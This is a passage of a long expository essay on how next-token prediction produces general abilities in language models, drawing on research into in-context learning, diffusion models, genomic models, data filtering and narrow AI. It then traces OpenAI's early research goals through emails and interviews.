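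Natural language has all of these properties. A minor character's name may occur hundreds of times in one novel and almost nowhere else. Storing facts about that character in the weights would barely lower the average loss, but looking back through the novel lowers it repeatedly. Other kinds of data have similar statistics, and researchers have since found in-context learning in models trained on genomes. Chan and colleagues got in-context learning only from transformers, whereas Xie and colleagues also got it from LSTMs, so whether an architecture learns in context may depend on how difficult the lookup is.

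### How many tasks a model needs to see

If a model only weighs concepts from its training data, it should fail on a task that isn't among them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using tasks they could count. Each task was a hidden list of numbers. Each input was another list of the same length, and its output was calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products and including a little noise. The model saw several inputs with their outputs, then had to predict the output for a new input.

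The researchers varied the number of hidden lists while keeping the total number of training sequences fixed. With up to about 64 lists, the model behaved like an ideal predictor that is given those lists and infers which one is in use, and it couldn't solve new tasks. Models trained on thousands of lists were able to solve them. In their smaller models, the change came at about 2^11.5 (roughly 2,900) lists, and beyond that point training looked much the same as with an unlimited supply of lists.

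Despite the "non-Bayesian" in the title, the general solution is close to a Bayesian one, but it allows for every possible list instead of only those in the training data. This makes it slightly worse than the best possible predictor on the training tasks and far better on new ones.

The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each task as a direction in ten dimensions and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Models trained on a narrow range did well only within it. Models trained on directions up to about 120 degrees away solved tasks in every direction, including those nearly opposite the fixed one. That training range covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions, so the untrained region was small, but it contained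 the tasks least like those in training, and an ideal predictor limited to the training range would have failed there.

A model can also lose the ability to learn in context. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used data that a model could predict either by reading labels from the context or by storing them in its weights. The model first learned in context, then came to rely on stored labels as the training loss kept falling. The same objective therefore favored the general ability at first and stored labels later, because stored labels predicted the training data better.

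### General learning before specialization

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the threshold and the later loss together. It studies both in three settings. The easiest to picture is a set of urns, each holding balls in its own mixture of colors. A training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the model must predict the next color.

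A *memorizing* predictor stores the mixture in every training urn and uses the draws to infer which urn they come from. A *generalizing* predictor uses only the colors drawn so far. If there are 32 possible colors and 5 of the first 20 balls were red, it gives red a probability of (5 + 1)/(20 + 32), or about 12%. The added 1 and 32 keep it from ruling out colors that haven't come up. The generalizing predictor works for any urn, but the memorizing one has a lower loss on urns from training.

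Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. The generalizing rule is simple, so the network can adopt it early. As training continues, evidence accumulates that memorizing predicts better, and the network switches to memorizing once that evidence outweighs the added complexity. Adding urns makes memorization more complex, which delays the switch. With very few urns, memorization is simple enough that the network memorizes from the start. A formula with three fitted numbers predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using their weights.

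*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing from the data alone for essentially the same setting. With D urns and K colors, storing every mixture takes about D × K numbers, and a model can specialize only once its training data contains more draws than that. For 512 urns and 32 colors, that is about 16,000 draws. Learning the counting rule takes about K²/2G draws regardless of the number of urns, where G is the average reduction in loss compared with guessing all colors equally. Doubling the number of urns therefore doubles the data needed to specialize but doesn't change when in-context learning starts.

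One-layer transformers followed both predictions, which had no fitted parameters. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general ability must eventually disappear as the training data grows, unless something limits the model's size or training. They also object to the word "memorizing", because the specialized network stores the mixtures rather than the individual sequences. It still generalizes to new draws from known urns.

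### From urns to language models

Nobody can apply these formulas to a language model yet, because web text isn't divided into a set number of tasks. If the effective number is very large, a model might never see enough data to specialize. The Pythia results fit this, since few-shot accuracy was still rising at the end of training in models of up to 6.9 billion weights, though it might decline with much longer training. Chan and colleagues found another possible reason why in-context learning lasts. A single model kept both in-context learning and stored knowledge when some items were very common and most were rare, as words are in natural language. Such a model could store frequent facts and still look up rare ones in the context.

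Some results from toy models reverse on real text. In Muşat and colleagues' simplified network, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, because a longer context contains more wrong places to look. Aoyama and colleagues found that on natural text, induction heads form after fewer updates when the context is longer. A longer context also contains more repetition and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each update, and these effects seem to outweigh the harder search.

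More varied training doesn't always help. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified attention model on regression tasks. Adding more training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks resembled the training tasks, but could raise it when the two were poorly matched. The formula's measure of task similarity also predicted how well ordinary transformers performed on regression. Using it for a language model would require a comparable measure of similarity between language tasks.

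## Whether breadth comes from the objective, the data, the architecture or scale

GPT-3 combined next-token prediction with a transformer, a large sample of the web and far more computation than GPT-2, so its results can't show which of these made it general. Other experiments have come closer to varying one factor at a time. Few isolate it completely, but together they suggest that the exact form of the objective matters much less than the data.

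### Objectives other than next-token prediction

Masked language models are trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. They can take their tasks from a prompt, as GPT-3 does, though many researchers gave up on them once GPT-3 showed this ability. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) shows that DeBERTa, an existing masked model, can learn from examples in a prompt without further training or changes to its architecture. The model needed only a different procedure for generating text. Masked and GPT-style models each did clearly better on some kinds of task, so the objective does affect what a model is good at.

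Diffusion language models use a version of the same task that also works for writing long texts. For each training passage, the software picks a random masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. At a low rate the model might see "She put the milk back in the ___", and at a higher one "She ___ the ___ back ___ the ___". To write an answer, the trained model starts from a fully masked response and predicts every token at once. It then hides some of its predictions again, often those with the lowest confidence, and repeats the process.

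This has more in common with next-token prediction than it seems, because the chain rule works in any order. The probability of "The cat slept" is also the probability of "slept" as the third word, times that of "The" as the first word given "slept", times that of "cat" given both. The diffusion loss averages over all such orders. Per token, it is

$$L_{\text{mask}}(q) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i \in M} -\log q(t_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\Big]$$

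where the number of hidden tokens, l, is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n, and M is a random set of l tokens. This is an upper bound on the model's loss for whole documents. A model with a low diffusion loss must therefore give real documents a high probability, just as a good next-token predictor does.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-weight diffusion model called LLaDA from scratch. They argue that in-context learning and similar abilities come from modeling the distribution of text, not specifically from doing so left to right. At 1 billion weights, they compared a diffusion model with a next-token model with the same architecture, data and settings. The larger models they compared shared the same data but differed slightly in size. On six benchmarks, the two kinds of model improved at similar overall rates as training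 computation grew. Diffusion did better on exam questions and grade-school math. It did worse on physical common sense, though that gap narrowed.

| | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Diffusion | Next token | Next token |
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 15 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), 5 examples | 65.9% | 65.4% | 45.9% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH), 3 examples | 49.8% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
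| School science questions (ARC-C), no examples | 47.9% | 53.1% | 46.3% |

LLaDA also beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse, where left-to-right training is a handicap. But the Llama models had different training data, so Nie and colleagues' matched comparisons are better evidence about the objective. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), however, reports that few-shot learning appears weaker in current diffusion models than in comparable next-token models, for reasons that researchers don't understand well. The cause may be a mismatch between the objective and the task, or diffusion models' smaller scale and more limited instruction training.

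Next-token prediction seems to need less computation than diffusion to learn from plentiful text. Three studies estimated that diffusion models need 16, 20 and 23 times as much computation to reach the same likelihood. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports substantially lowering the 16-fold figure. Nie and colleagues had objected to that figure because likelihood is an indirect measure of how well a model does tasks, and because the diffusion loss is only a bound on likelihood.

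Diffusion models outperform next-token models when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that next-token models soon began to overfit after repeated passes over the same text, while diffusion models kept benefiting. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion model with 1 billion weights, trained repeatedly on only 1 billion different tokens, scored above 56% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and above 33% on MMLU. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The cause is disputed. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage to the random hiding of tokens, which makes memorization harder, and reports that next-token models did as well or better with similar protection. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise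 helped next-token models, but not enough to match diffusion models.

More recent diffusion models are larger but not always better evidence. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to 100 billion weights. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* describes the company's commercial diffusion model as comparable to low-cost frontier models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's DiffusionGemma can't settle whether breadth comes from the objective, because its developers started from Gemma 4, a next-token model. Thakoor (2026) reports in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* that the conversion used less than 10% of the original model's token budget, so most of the model's training was ordinary next-token prediction.

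Which pretraining objective gives the broadest generalization can also depend on the training that follows. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) compared next-token and masked training in several kinds of transformer. Immediately after pretraining, the best zero-shot results came from next-token training in a GPT-style model, which reads only the preceding text. After further training on many labeled tasks, the best results came from masked pretraining in an encoder-decoder, which uses one part of the network to read the input and another to write the output.

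All of these objectives train a model to predict part of a text from the rest. The experiments therefore show that breadth doesn't require left-to-right prediction, but they provide little evidence about objectives that don't involve predicting the data.

### Other architectures

All the models compared above use transformers or closely related architectures, so comparing them can't show whether the transformer is essential. In earlier work, replacing GPT-1's transformer with an LSTM lowered its average score, but Xie and colleagues' small LSTMs did learn in context.

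Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer and four networks that carry a running memory forward on the same next-token tasks. The four were a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, and two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba-2. In one task, an imaginary walker moves left or right or stays still on a line of five positions, and the network predicts the next move. All five networks learned to predict only legal moves.

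The researchers then tested whether the networks had learned to track the walker's position. They gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on a few labeled sequences. A network that tracks position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the LSTM scored 0.78, Mamba-2 0.62, the other two memory-based networks 0.57 each and the transformer 0.48. But on Othello, the transformer scored highest on this measure, and none of the networks did well overall.

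These results count against the idea that transformers have a special ability to find the structure behind a sequence, though they come from small networks on toy problems and don't mean that an LSTM would make a better chatbot. Transformers' advantage for language may have more to do with how efficiently they learn from large amounts of text.

### In-context learning from DNA

Chan and colleagues traced in-context learning to statistical properties of the training data that natural language has, and perhaps only language has them. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Evo 2, a family of models that predict the next nucleotide in DNA, with a vocabulary of essentially four letters (A, C, G and T). The largest Evo 2 model has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, using about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations.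 The paper compared Evo 2 with Qwen3 language models before instruction training. The largest Qwen3 model in the comparison has 14 billion weights and took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

The researchers needed tasks that worked in either alphabet and didn't depend on knowledge of words or genes. They wrote 30 simple operations on strings of eight bits, such as reversing the string, flipping every bit or filling the string with whichever bit is more common. They then combined pairs of operations to make 70 more tasks and checked that no two of the 100 tasks gave the same outputs for all 256 possible strings.

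Each prompt contained between 1 and 128 worked examples followed by a new input. For Evo 2, two randomly chosen nucleotides represented 0 and 1, and a third separated the examples. Suppose A means 0, C means 1 and the rule is to flip every bit. The example 01011100 → 10100011 then becomes "ACACCCAACACAAACC", with nothing to mark where the output begins. The prompts for Qwen3 had the same format but used random digits instead of nucleotides. The symbols changed on every trial, and an answer counted as correct only if all eight bits were right.

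| Accuracy with | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 1 billion weights | 13.1% | 18.2% | 23.8% | 30.8% |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | 14.5% | 22.6% | 29.8% | 41.0% |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | 15.0% | 21.6% | 28.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.1% | 16.4% | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5% | 19.6% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 33.8% |

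Each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. From 1 to 128 examples, the average gain per doubling was 3.7 points for the largest Evo 2 model and 2.8 for the largest Qwen3 model. A baseline that always guessed the most common output in the prompt did not improve with more examples, and every model eventually beat it. The models must therefore have been using the new input and not just copying common answers.

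The two families were good at somewhat different things. Breslow and colleagues counted how many of the eight input bits affect a task's output. Both models were nearly perfect when none did and performed similarly when one did. When four did, Qwen3's accuracy was below 20% and Evo 2's was above 40%, but both were around 20% when all eight did. With 128 examples, Evo 2 flipped every bit correctly in five of eight trials (62.5%) and Qwen3 in none. Qwen3 was better at shifting a string one place to the right and at some tasks that depend on a count, such as finding the less common bit. The researchers suggest that shifts may be hard for Evo 2 because they are rare in DNA, where losing a single letter can ruin a protein. Each single-task figure comes from only eight trials, though.

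Evo 2's higher scores don't mean it learns better in context than a language model. Breslow and colleagues point out that Evo 2 was trained on long sequences of a few repeated symbols, much like the prompts, while Qwen3's training data contains very little of this. Qwen3 copies a string easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks, but it succeeded in only 12.5% of trials with the unfamiliar format. It did much better when the researchers switched to 0s and 1s, probably because it had seen bit strings in training. They describe their result as an existence proof.

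They also tested the 7-billion-weight Evo 2 on a real biological task: judging whether a stretch of human DNA was a promoter, a region that helps switch on a gene. Its accuracy was 48.2% with one example, 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy with 16 examples to 50.2%, so the model was learning from the labels.

Evo 2 mixes attention layers with convolution layers, which combine nearby positions in a fixed pattern, so it differs from Qwen3 in both architecture and data. It still learns in context, which shows that in-context learning requires neither human language nor a pure transformer. If the ability had disappeared, the experiment couldn't have shown which change was responsible. But Evo 2's generality is very limited, since it can learn a new rule for strings of nucleotides but can't learn a human language from DNA.

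### Accurate predictions without the law behind them

Narrow data can also produce a model that predicts almost perfectly but transfers badly. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits would also learn Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler had described the planets' paths accurately in the 17th century, and Newton later explained them with this law, which also applies to many other problems.

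They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and wrote the positions of each sun and its planets as tokens, 20 billion in all. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned something like Newton's law, a small amount of training should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is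 the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

The test may be slightly unfair. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so the orbits may have contained little information about m₂. But the force also depends on distance, which the model could work out from the positions, so missing information about mass can't explain why none of the five formulas contained an inverse-square law.

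A better explanation is that the law wasn't necessary, because a collection of shortcuts can be enough to continue an orbit. Vafa and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. The wrong boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that OthelloGPT represented squares less reliably when they didn't affect the next move.

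The orbit data was also large but narrow. It contained 10 million solar systems, but the only task was to predict where each body would be next. A physics textbook uses Newton's law of gravity to discuss tides, falling apples and the weight of an astronaut on the Moon, so a model that learned the law could lower its loss in many places. We don't know whether broader physics data would have led this transformer to the law, but in the regression experiments on task diversity, networks learned a general method only once the training data contained enough different tasks.

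### Taking a subject out of the data

If breadth comes from the data, removing a subject should remove the corresponding ability and leave the others mostly intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch with and without text about biology that could be used to make a weapon. The simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a trained classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering did not shorten training.

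| Test | No filter | Blocklist only | Blocklist, then classifier in final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target biology, without seeing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
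| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The second row is the more reliable measure of biology knowledge, because a model that sees all the options can sometimes guess the answer from their wording. On that test, both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from chance. The average on general tests fell by half a point with one filter and rose by almost two points with the other, so there is no sign that filtering reduced general ability. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology.

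However, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filter had removed their knowledge of the subject but not their general ability to learn from a prompt.

Removing whole documents is imprecise, since a page about farming may include one sentence about vaccines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, an idea that came partly from the scraps of French that GPT-2 had learned from. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping biology, using a classifier to mark the medical tokens. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

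With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, and the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The scores of the models with token filtering fell slightly in biology but not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities.

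The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. More computation helped both, but the filtered models still couldn't reconstruct medical knowledge from the remaining data. Abilities that depend less on specific facts may be easier to reconstruct, as translation into English was for Briakou and colleagues' larger model.

### Why some narrow skills may need broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models for mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. Breadth may therefore be more than the collection of separate abilities, each with its own data, that the filtering experiments suggest. If each ability needed only its own data, developers could get an excellent Python model by training it on Python alone.

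Their explanation is that a hard skill may be built from easier ones. They tested this with parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to find the parity of a different group of four bits. In the hard task, it had to find the parity of all 16. A network that has learned the easy tasks can combine their four answers to solve the hard one. If it starts with the hard task, it gets almost no help from the gradient, because knowing only 15 of the bits makes it no easier to guess the parity of all 16. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle was hard for a similar reason.

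The researchers trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 learned the hard one, usually within 200 million samples, while none of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone had learned it after 2 billion. Broad training supplied the intermediate steps, so it was useful even to someone who wanted only the final skill.

Michaud and colleagues describe the task as "fairly contrived". They note that developers can train many useful narrow systems on narrow data, and that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large collection of text. Parity is also an extreme case, since partial success at most real skills earns some reward. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can require broad training, but not how often this happens.

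They also tried to make a small model that only predicts Python code. Starting from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, they deleted parts of the network and trained the remainder on Python. For a given size and amount of new data, this worked much better than training a small model from scratch, or training one to imitate a larger general model. The comparison doesn't count the huge amount of text used to train Llama, so it's relevant mainly to people who already have a general model. After enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least useful for Python. The skill was evidently not stored in a separate set of "Python neurons". This is a practical difficulty for proposals to permit only narrow AI, although it doesn't rule out narrow systems built from suitable data from the start.

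### Is the objective narrow?

The next-token loss is an average over documents from the training distribution, so the data is part of the objective. If the documents are Vafa and colleagues' simulations, minimizing the loss means predicting where planets will be. If they are DNA sequences, it means predicting nucleotides. If they are a large part of the web, it means predicting recipes, court rulings, chess games and proofs. The loss formula is the same in each case, but the knowledge needed to minimize it depends on the data. "Narrow objective" is therefore a fair description of the formula but a misleading one of the training as a whole.

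Scale lets a model pick up more of the rare skills that the data rewards. It also improves in-context learning, but only up to a point. In Breslow and colleagues' tests with 128 examples, Evo 2 improved by about 10 points between 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but hardly at all between 7 billion and 40 billion.

Scale without varied data doesn't produce the breadth of a language model. The largest Evo 2 used about 70% as much training computation as the largest Qwen3 in the comparison, but it learned only about nucleotide sequences. In language models, scale and variety usually grow together, because a developer who needs trillions of tokens of text has to collect writing on almost every subject. Breadth that comes from the data is therefore easily credited to scale. It is less clear how far scale could make up for data of only moderate variety. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had 109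 million weights and Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion, both tiny by 2026 standards, and a much larger model might generalize further from the same data.

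## What the researchers were trying to build

The best evidence of whether researchers wanted or expected a general system is what they wrote before they knew the results, since experiments on data and objectives can't show either. OpenAI's record is unusually full, because many of its founders' emails became public during a lawsuit. The founders wanted general intelligence from the beginning, but for the first few years they pursued it mainly through games, and language models were a side project.

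### A laboratory founded to build general AI

In June 2015, Sam Altman proposed a laboratory to Elon Musk and wrote that its mission "would be to create the first general AI". The message appears in *OpenAI email archives*, compiled mostly from court documents in Musk's case against the company. The public announcement that December, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), was more cautious. OpenAI described existing systems as "impressive but narrow" and expected researchers to keep removing their limits, in the extreme case until AI matched people at virtually every intellectual task.

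The announcement also recalled that people had once expected solving chess to lead them to the methods behind human-level intelligence, but the solution turned out to be a search over a huge number of moves, which was much less general than they had hoped. The idea of getting generality as a byproduct of a narrow goal was therefore already old in 2015, and it had failed in chess, its most famous test.

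OpenAI tried a broader version of the same idea. *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016) announced three projects: a robot that does housework, an agent that carries out complex instructions given in ordinary language, and a single agent that plays many different games. The founders said they wanted this work to produce general learning algorithms as well as solutions to the specific problems. They planned to measure progress by how well an agent achieves its user's goals in a wide range of environments. All the environments would share one format for observations and actions, so that the same agent could attempt every task.

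In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that the founders wanted an AI that could use a screen, keyboard and mouse, and he dates the idea to November 2015. His account is probably right in outline, since the 2016 plan already had a single agent and a common interface.

The 2016 measure closely resembles Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. OpenAI's plan names DeepMind's work on games as an inspiration. In 2015, DeepMind had shown that one learning algorithm could master many Atari games from screen pixels, although it trained a separate network for each game. Both laboratories were openly trying to build general agents, and both relied heavily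 on reinforcement learning.

DeepMind eventually put many of these skills into one set of weights. Its Gato model (2022) had about 1.2 billion weights and trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. The developers converted recordings of these tasks into tokens and trained Gato to predict them, much as a language model predicts text. The developers chose all the tasks, so Gato's breadth wasn't really a byproduct, even though its objective was next-token prediction.

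### The early bet on self-play

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published internal emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as part of its defense against Musk. The company chose which emails to release and redacted some passages, so they can't show everything its leaders believed. But the dispute was about money and control, so OpenAI had little to gain by misrepresenting which research it had favored in 2017.

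In February 2016, research director Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the field still lacked key ideas. He listed transfer, lifelong learning and learning without labels among the unsolved problems, and added, "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now."

By June 2017, Sutskever's favorite route to AGI was *self-play*, in which an agent trains by competing against copies of itself or other agents that are also learning. An opponent of similar ability always provides the right level of challenge, because the agent can win only by outsmarting it. When one side improves, the other has to improve too, and Sutskever saw no upper limit to this. He thought self-play could produce "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

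This argument resembles the one for next-token prediction because in both, a simple objective rewards skills it doesn't specify. Sutskever was looking for a training process in which general intelligence would develop because it helped agents win, rather than planning to list the components of intelligence and train each one. OpenAI was trying to get generality as a byproduct in the "unspecified" sense, and it expected the objective to be competition.

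The main testbed was Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. Sutskever's June update to Musk also covered robot hands, learning new games quickly, and agents that develop a language of their own. It didn't mention models trained on human text, unless they were among the "few more cool smaller projects" at the end. OpenAI had announced the sentiment neuron, which it found in such a model, only two months earlier.

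OpenAI also trained its early language models on little hardware, even though it believed progress depended on very large experiments. It trained the network with the sentiment neuron on four graphics processors (GPUs) for a month. By July 2017, the company had 600 GPUs and wanted 5,000. According to *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2*, GPT-1 took eight GPUs for a month the following year. The training figures cover only the final runs, so the whole projects must have used more.

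Sutskever also wrote in July 2017 that within three years AI should solve robotics completely, settle a long-standing unproven theorem, consistently win programming competitions and power convincing chatbots, though none that could pass the Turing test. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use enough computation to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected finding that algorithm to take two to four more years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

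Three years later, only the forecast about chatbots was arguably correct. AI has since made important contributions to mathematics, including Astra's help with the result on prime gaps, but Astra is built on a language model and didn't come out of a simulated competition. Sutskever was right to expect much broader abilities from more computation, but he expected them too early and from the wrong training environment.

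The preference for games lasted into 2018. That January, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path" to AGI in self-play, and that Dota and DeepMind's AlphaGo had validated it. He also listed ten leading AI results from the previous five years, and the sentiment neuron wasn't among them. In April, Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, passed on news from Altman that the Dota system was improving sharply, which was apparently making people inside the company worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. She sent that message less than two months before GPT-1 came out, according to the date in *OpenAI email archives*.

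### What the language papers said they were for

Alec Radford, who led the early work on language models, was interested in learning from unlabeled data before he joined OpenAI. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1* begins with a 2015 paper that Radford wrote with Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala about generating images. They trained a network on unlabeled images and reused its features for classification. The images it generated were impressive for the time, but the researchers also wanted the features, because labeled images were scarce and unlabeled ones were practically unlimited.

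Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever had the same purpose when they trained their network on Amazon reviews. In the 2017 announcement, OpenAI says they were exploring whether they could learn good representations "as a side effect of language modeling". That is about the closest phrase to "byproduct" in the record, but the researchers were looking for this side effect and had little use for a program that wrote product reviews.

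In their paper, the researchers wrote that it was "not immediately clear" that predicting the next character would lead a network to learn high-level features. They intended to get useful features but didn't predict what form these would take, and they were "very surprised" to find an interpretable one for sentiment. They then guessed that large networks trained to predict the next step in their input would often learn such features, and suggested trying a broader range of text and even predicting frames of video. This was a good forecast for April 2017, but it concerned features that people could reuse in classifiers. They didn't predict that someone would be able to type a request and have the model carry it out.

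GPT-1's stated purpose was to get better results when labeled data was scarce by also training on abundant unlabeled text. Radford and colleagues wanted a method that worked on many tasks, and they tested it on many, but they fine-tuned a separate model for each one, so the finished systems were not general.

In the February 2019 GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues wrote that they would like to move toward "more general systems which can perform many tasks", eventually without a labeled dataset for each one. They chose varied training text with this goal in mind, so it is hard to call multitask ability unintended from then on.

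GPT-3's developers, Brown and colleagues, extended the goal to learning from examples. They objected that fine-tuning still needed a new dataset for every task, whereas people can often do a new task after a short instruction or a few demonstrations. They said they would like language systems to someday have the same fluidity and generality. By 2020, then, OpenAI was enlarging a language model partly to test for a general ability.

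### How the participants remember it

The best first-hand account of the years between these papers comes from interviews in Levy's 2023 *Wired* article, *What Does OpenAI Really Want?* Radford told Levy that language models were then "seen as novelty toys" that occasionally produced a sensible sentence. He wanted neural networks that could hold a lucid conversation, but his immediate goal was to find any task for which a language model might be useful. His first experiment, which used two billion Reddit comments, failed. Brockman says Radford's colleagues let him continue because they thought he was talented, and admits that "nothing was working" at OpenAI at the time.

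Researchers at Google described the transformer in 2017, and Sutskever saw its importance early. Brockman recalls him saying that this was what they had been waiting for. Radford says he made more progress in two weeks with the new architecture than in the previous two years, and concluded that it would help most at a large scale. He also remembers a late night in the office when he kept naming things that a model surely couldn't do. Each time he wrote a quick test, and the model could "kind of do" it. This suggests that even the person who built the model hadn't predicted its particular abilities.

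All of this comes from people looking back after ChatGPT had made them famous, and people tend to improve a story in retelling it. One detail can be checked against the 2017 paper. Levy writes that limited computing power led Radford to use a smaller dataset of Amazon reviews. The paper calls the reviews "a very large corpus" and says the researchers chose them because they resembled the text in the task they cared about. Both explanations could be true, since 82 million reviews are fewer than two billion Reddit comments, but Levy's makes the discovery sound more accidental.

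Hindsight can also make people seem more farsighted. Wikipedia's article on *Alec Radford* reports that the sentiment neuron led Sutskever to think a later model, trained on more varied language, could map far more kinds of meaning and eventually become a "learned core module" for superintelligence. That may be true, but the emails to Musk from that June and July about how to reach AGI describe self-play in this role. Either Sutskever hadn't yet formed the view, or he didn't consider it strong enough to mention to the company's main funder.

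Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. Brockman was testifying for the other side in Musk's lawsuit, about events almost ten years earlier, so the wording deserves some caution. But a low opinion of language models was common then, and Radford remembers it too.

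### When language models became the route

OpenAI was already scaling up to build general intelligence in 2017. In his budget that July, Sutskever asked for exponentially growing spending on hardware and estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. The company later changed the kind of model it wanted to scale.

The change seems to have come between GPT-1 in June 2018 and GPT-2 in February 2019. Even in December 2018, Altman's progress report to Musk put language third, after Dota and robot hands. Altman described "fast progress" and hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot the following year. After a redacted passage, he added that learning without labels might produce models that never make an image-classification mistake a person wouldn't. These hopes were modest compared with those in the GPT-2 paper, which appeared two months later and presents a language model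 as a possible basis for systems that do many tasks.

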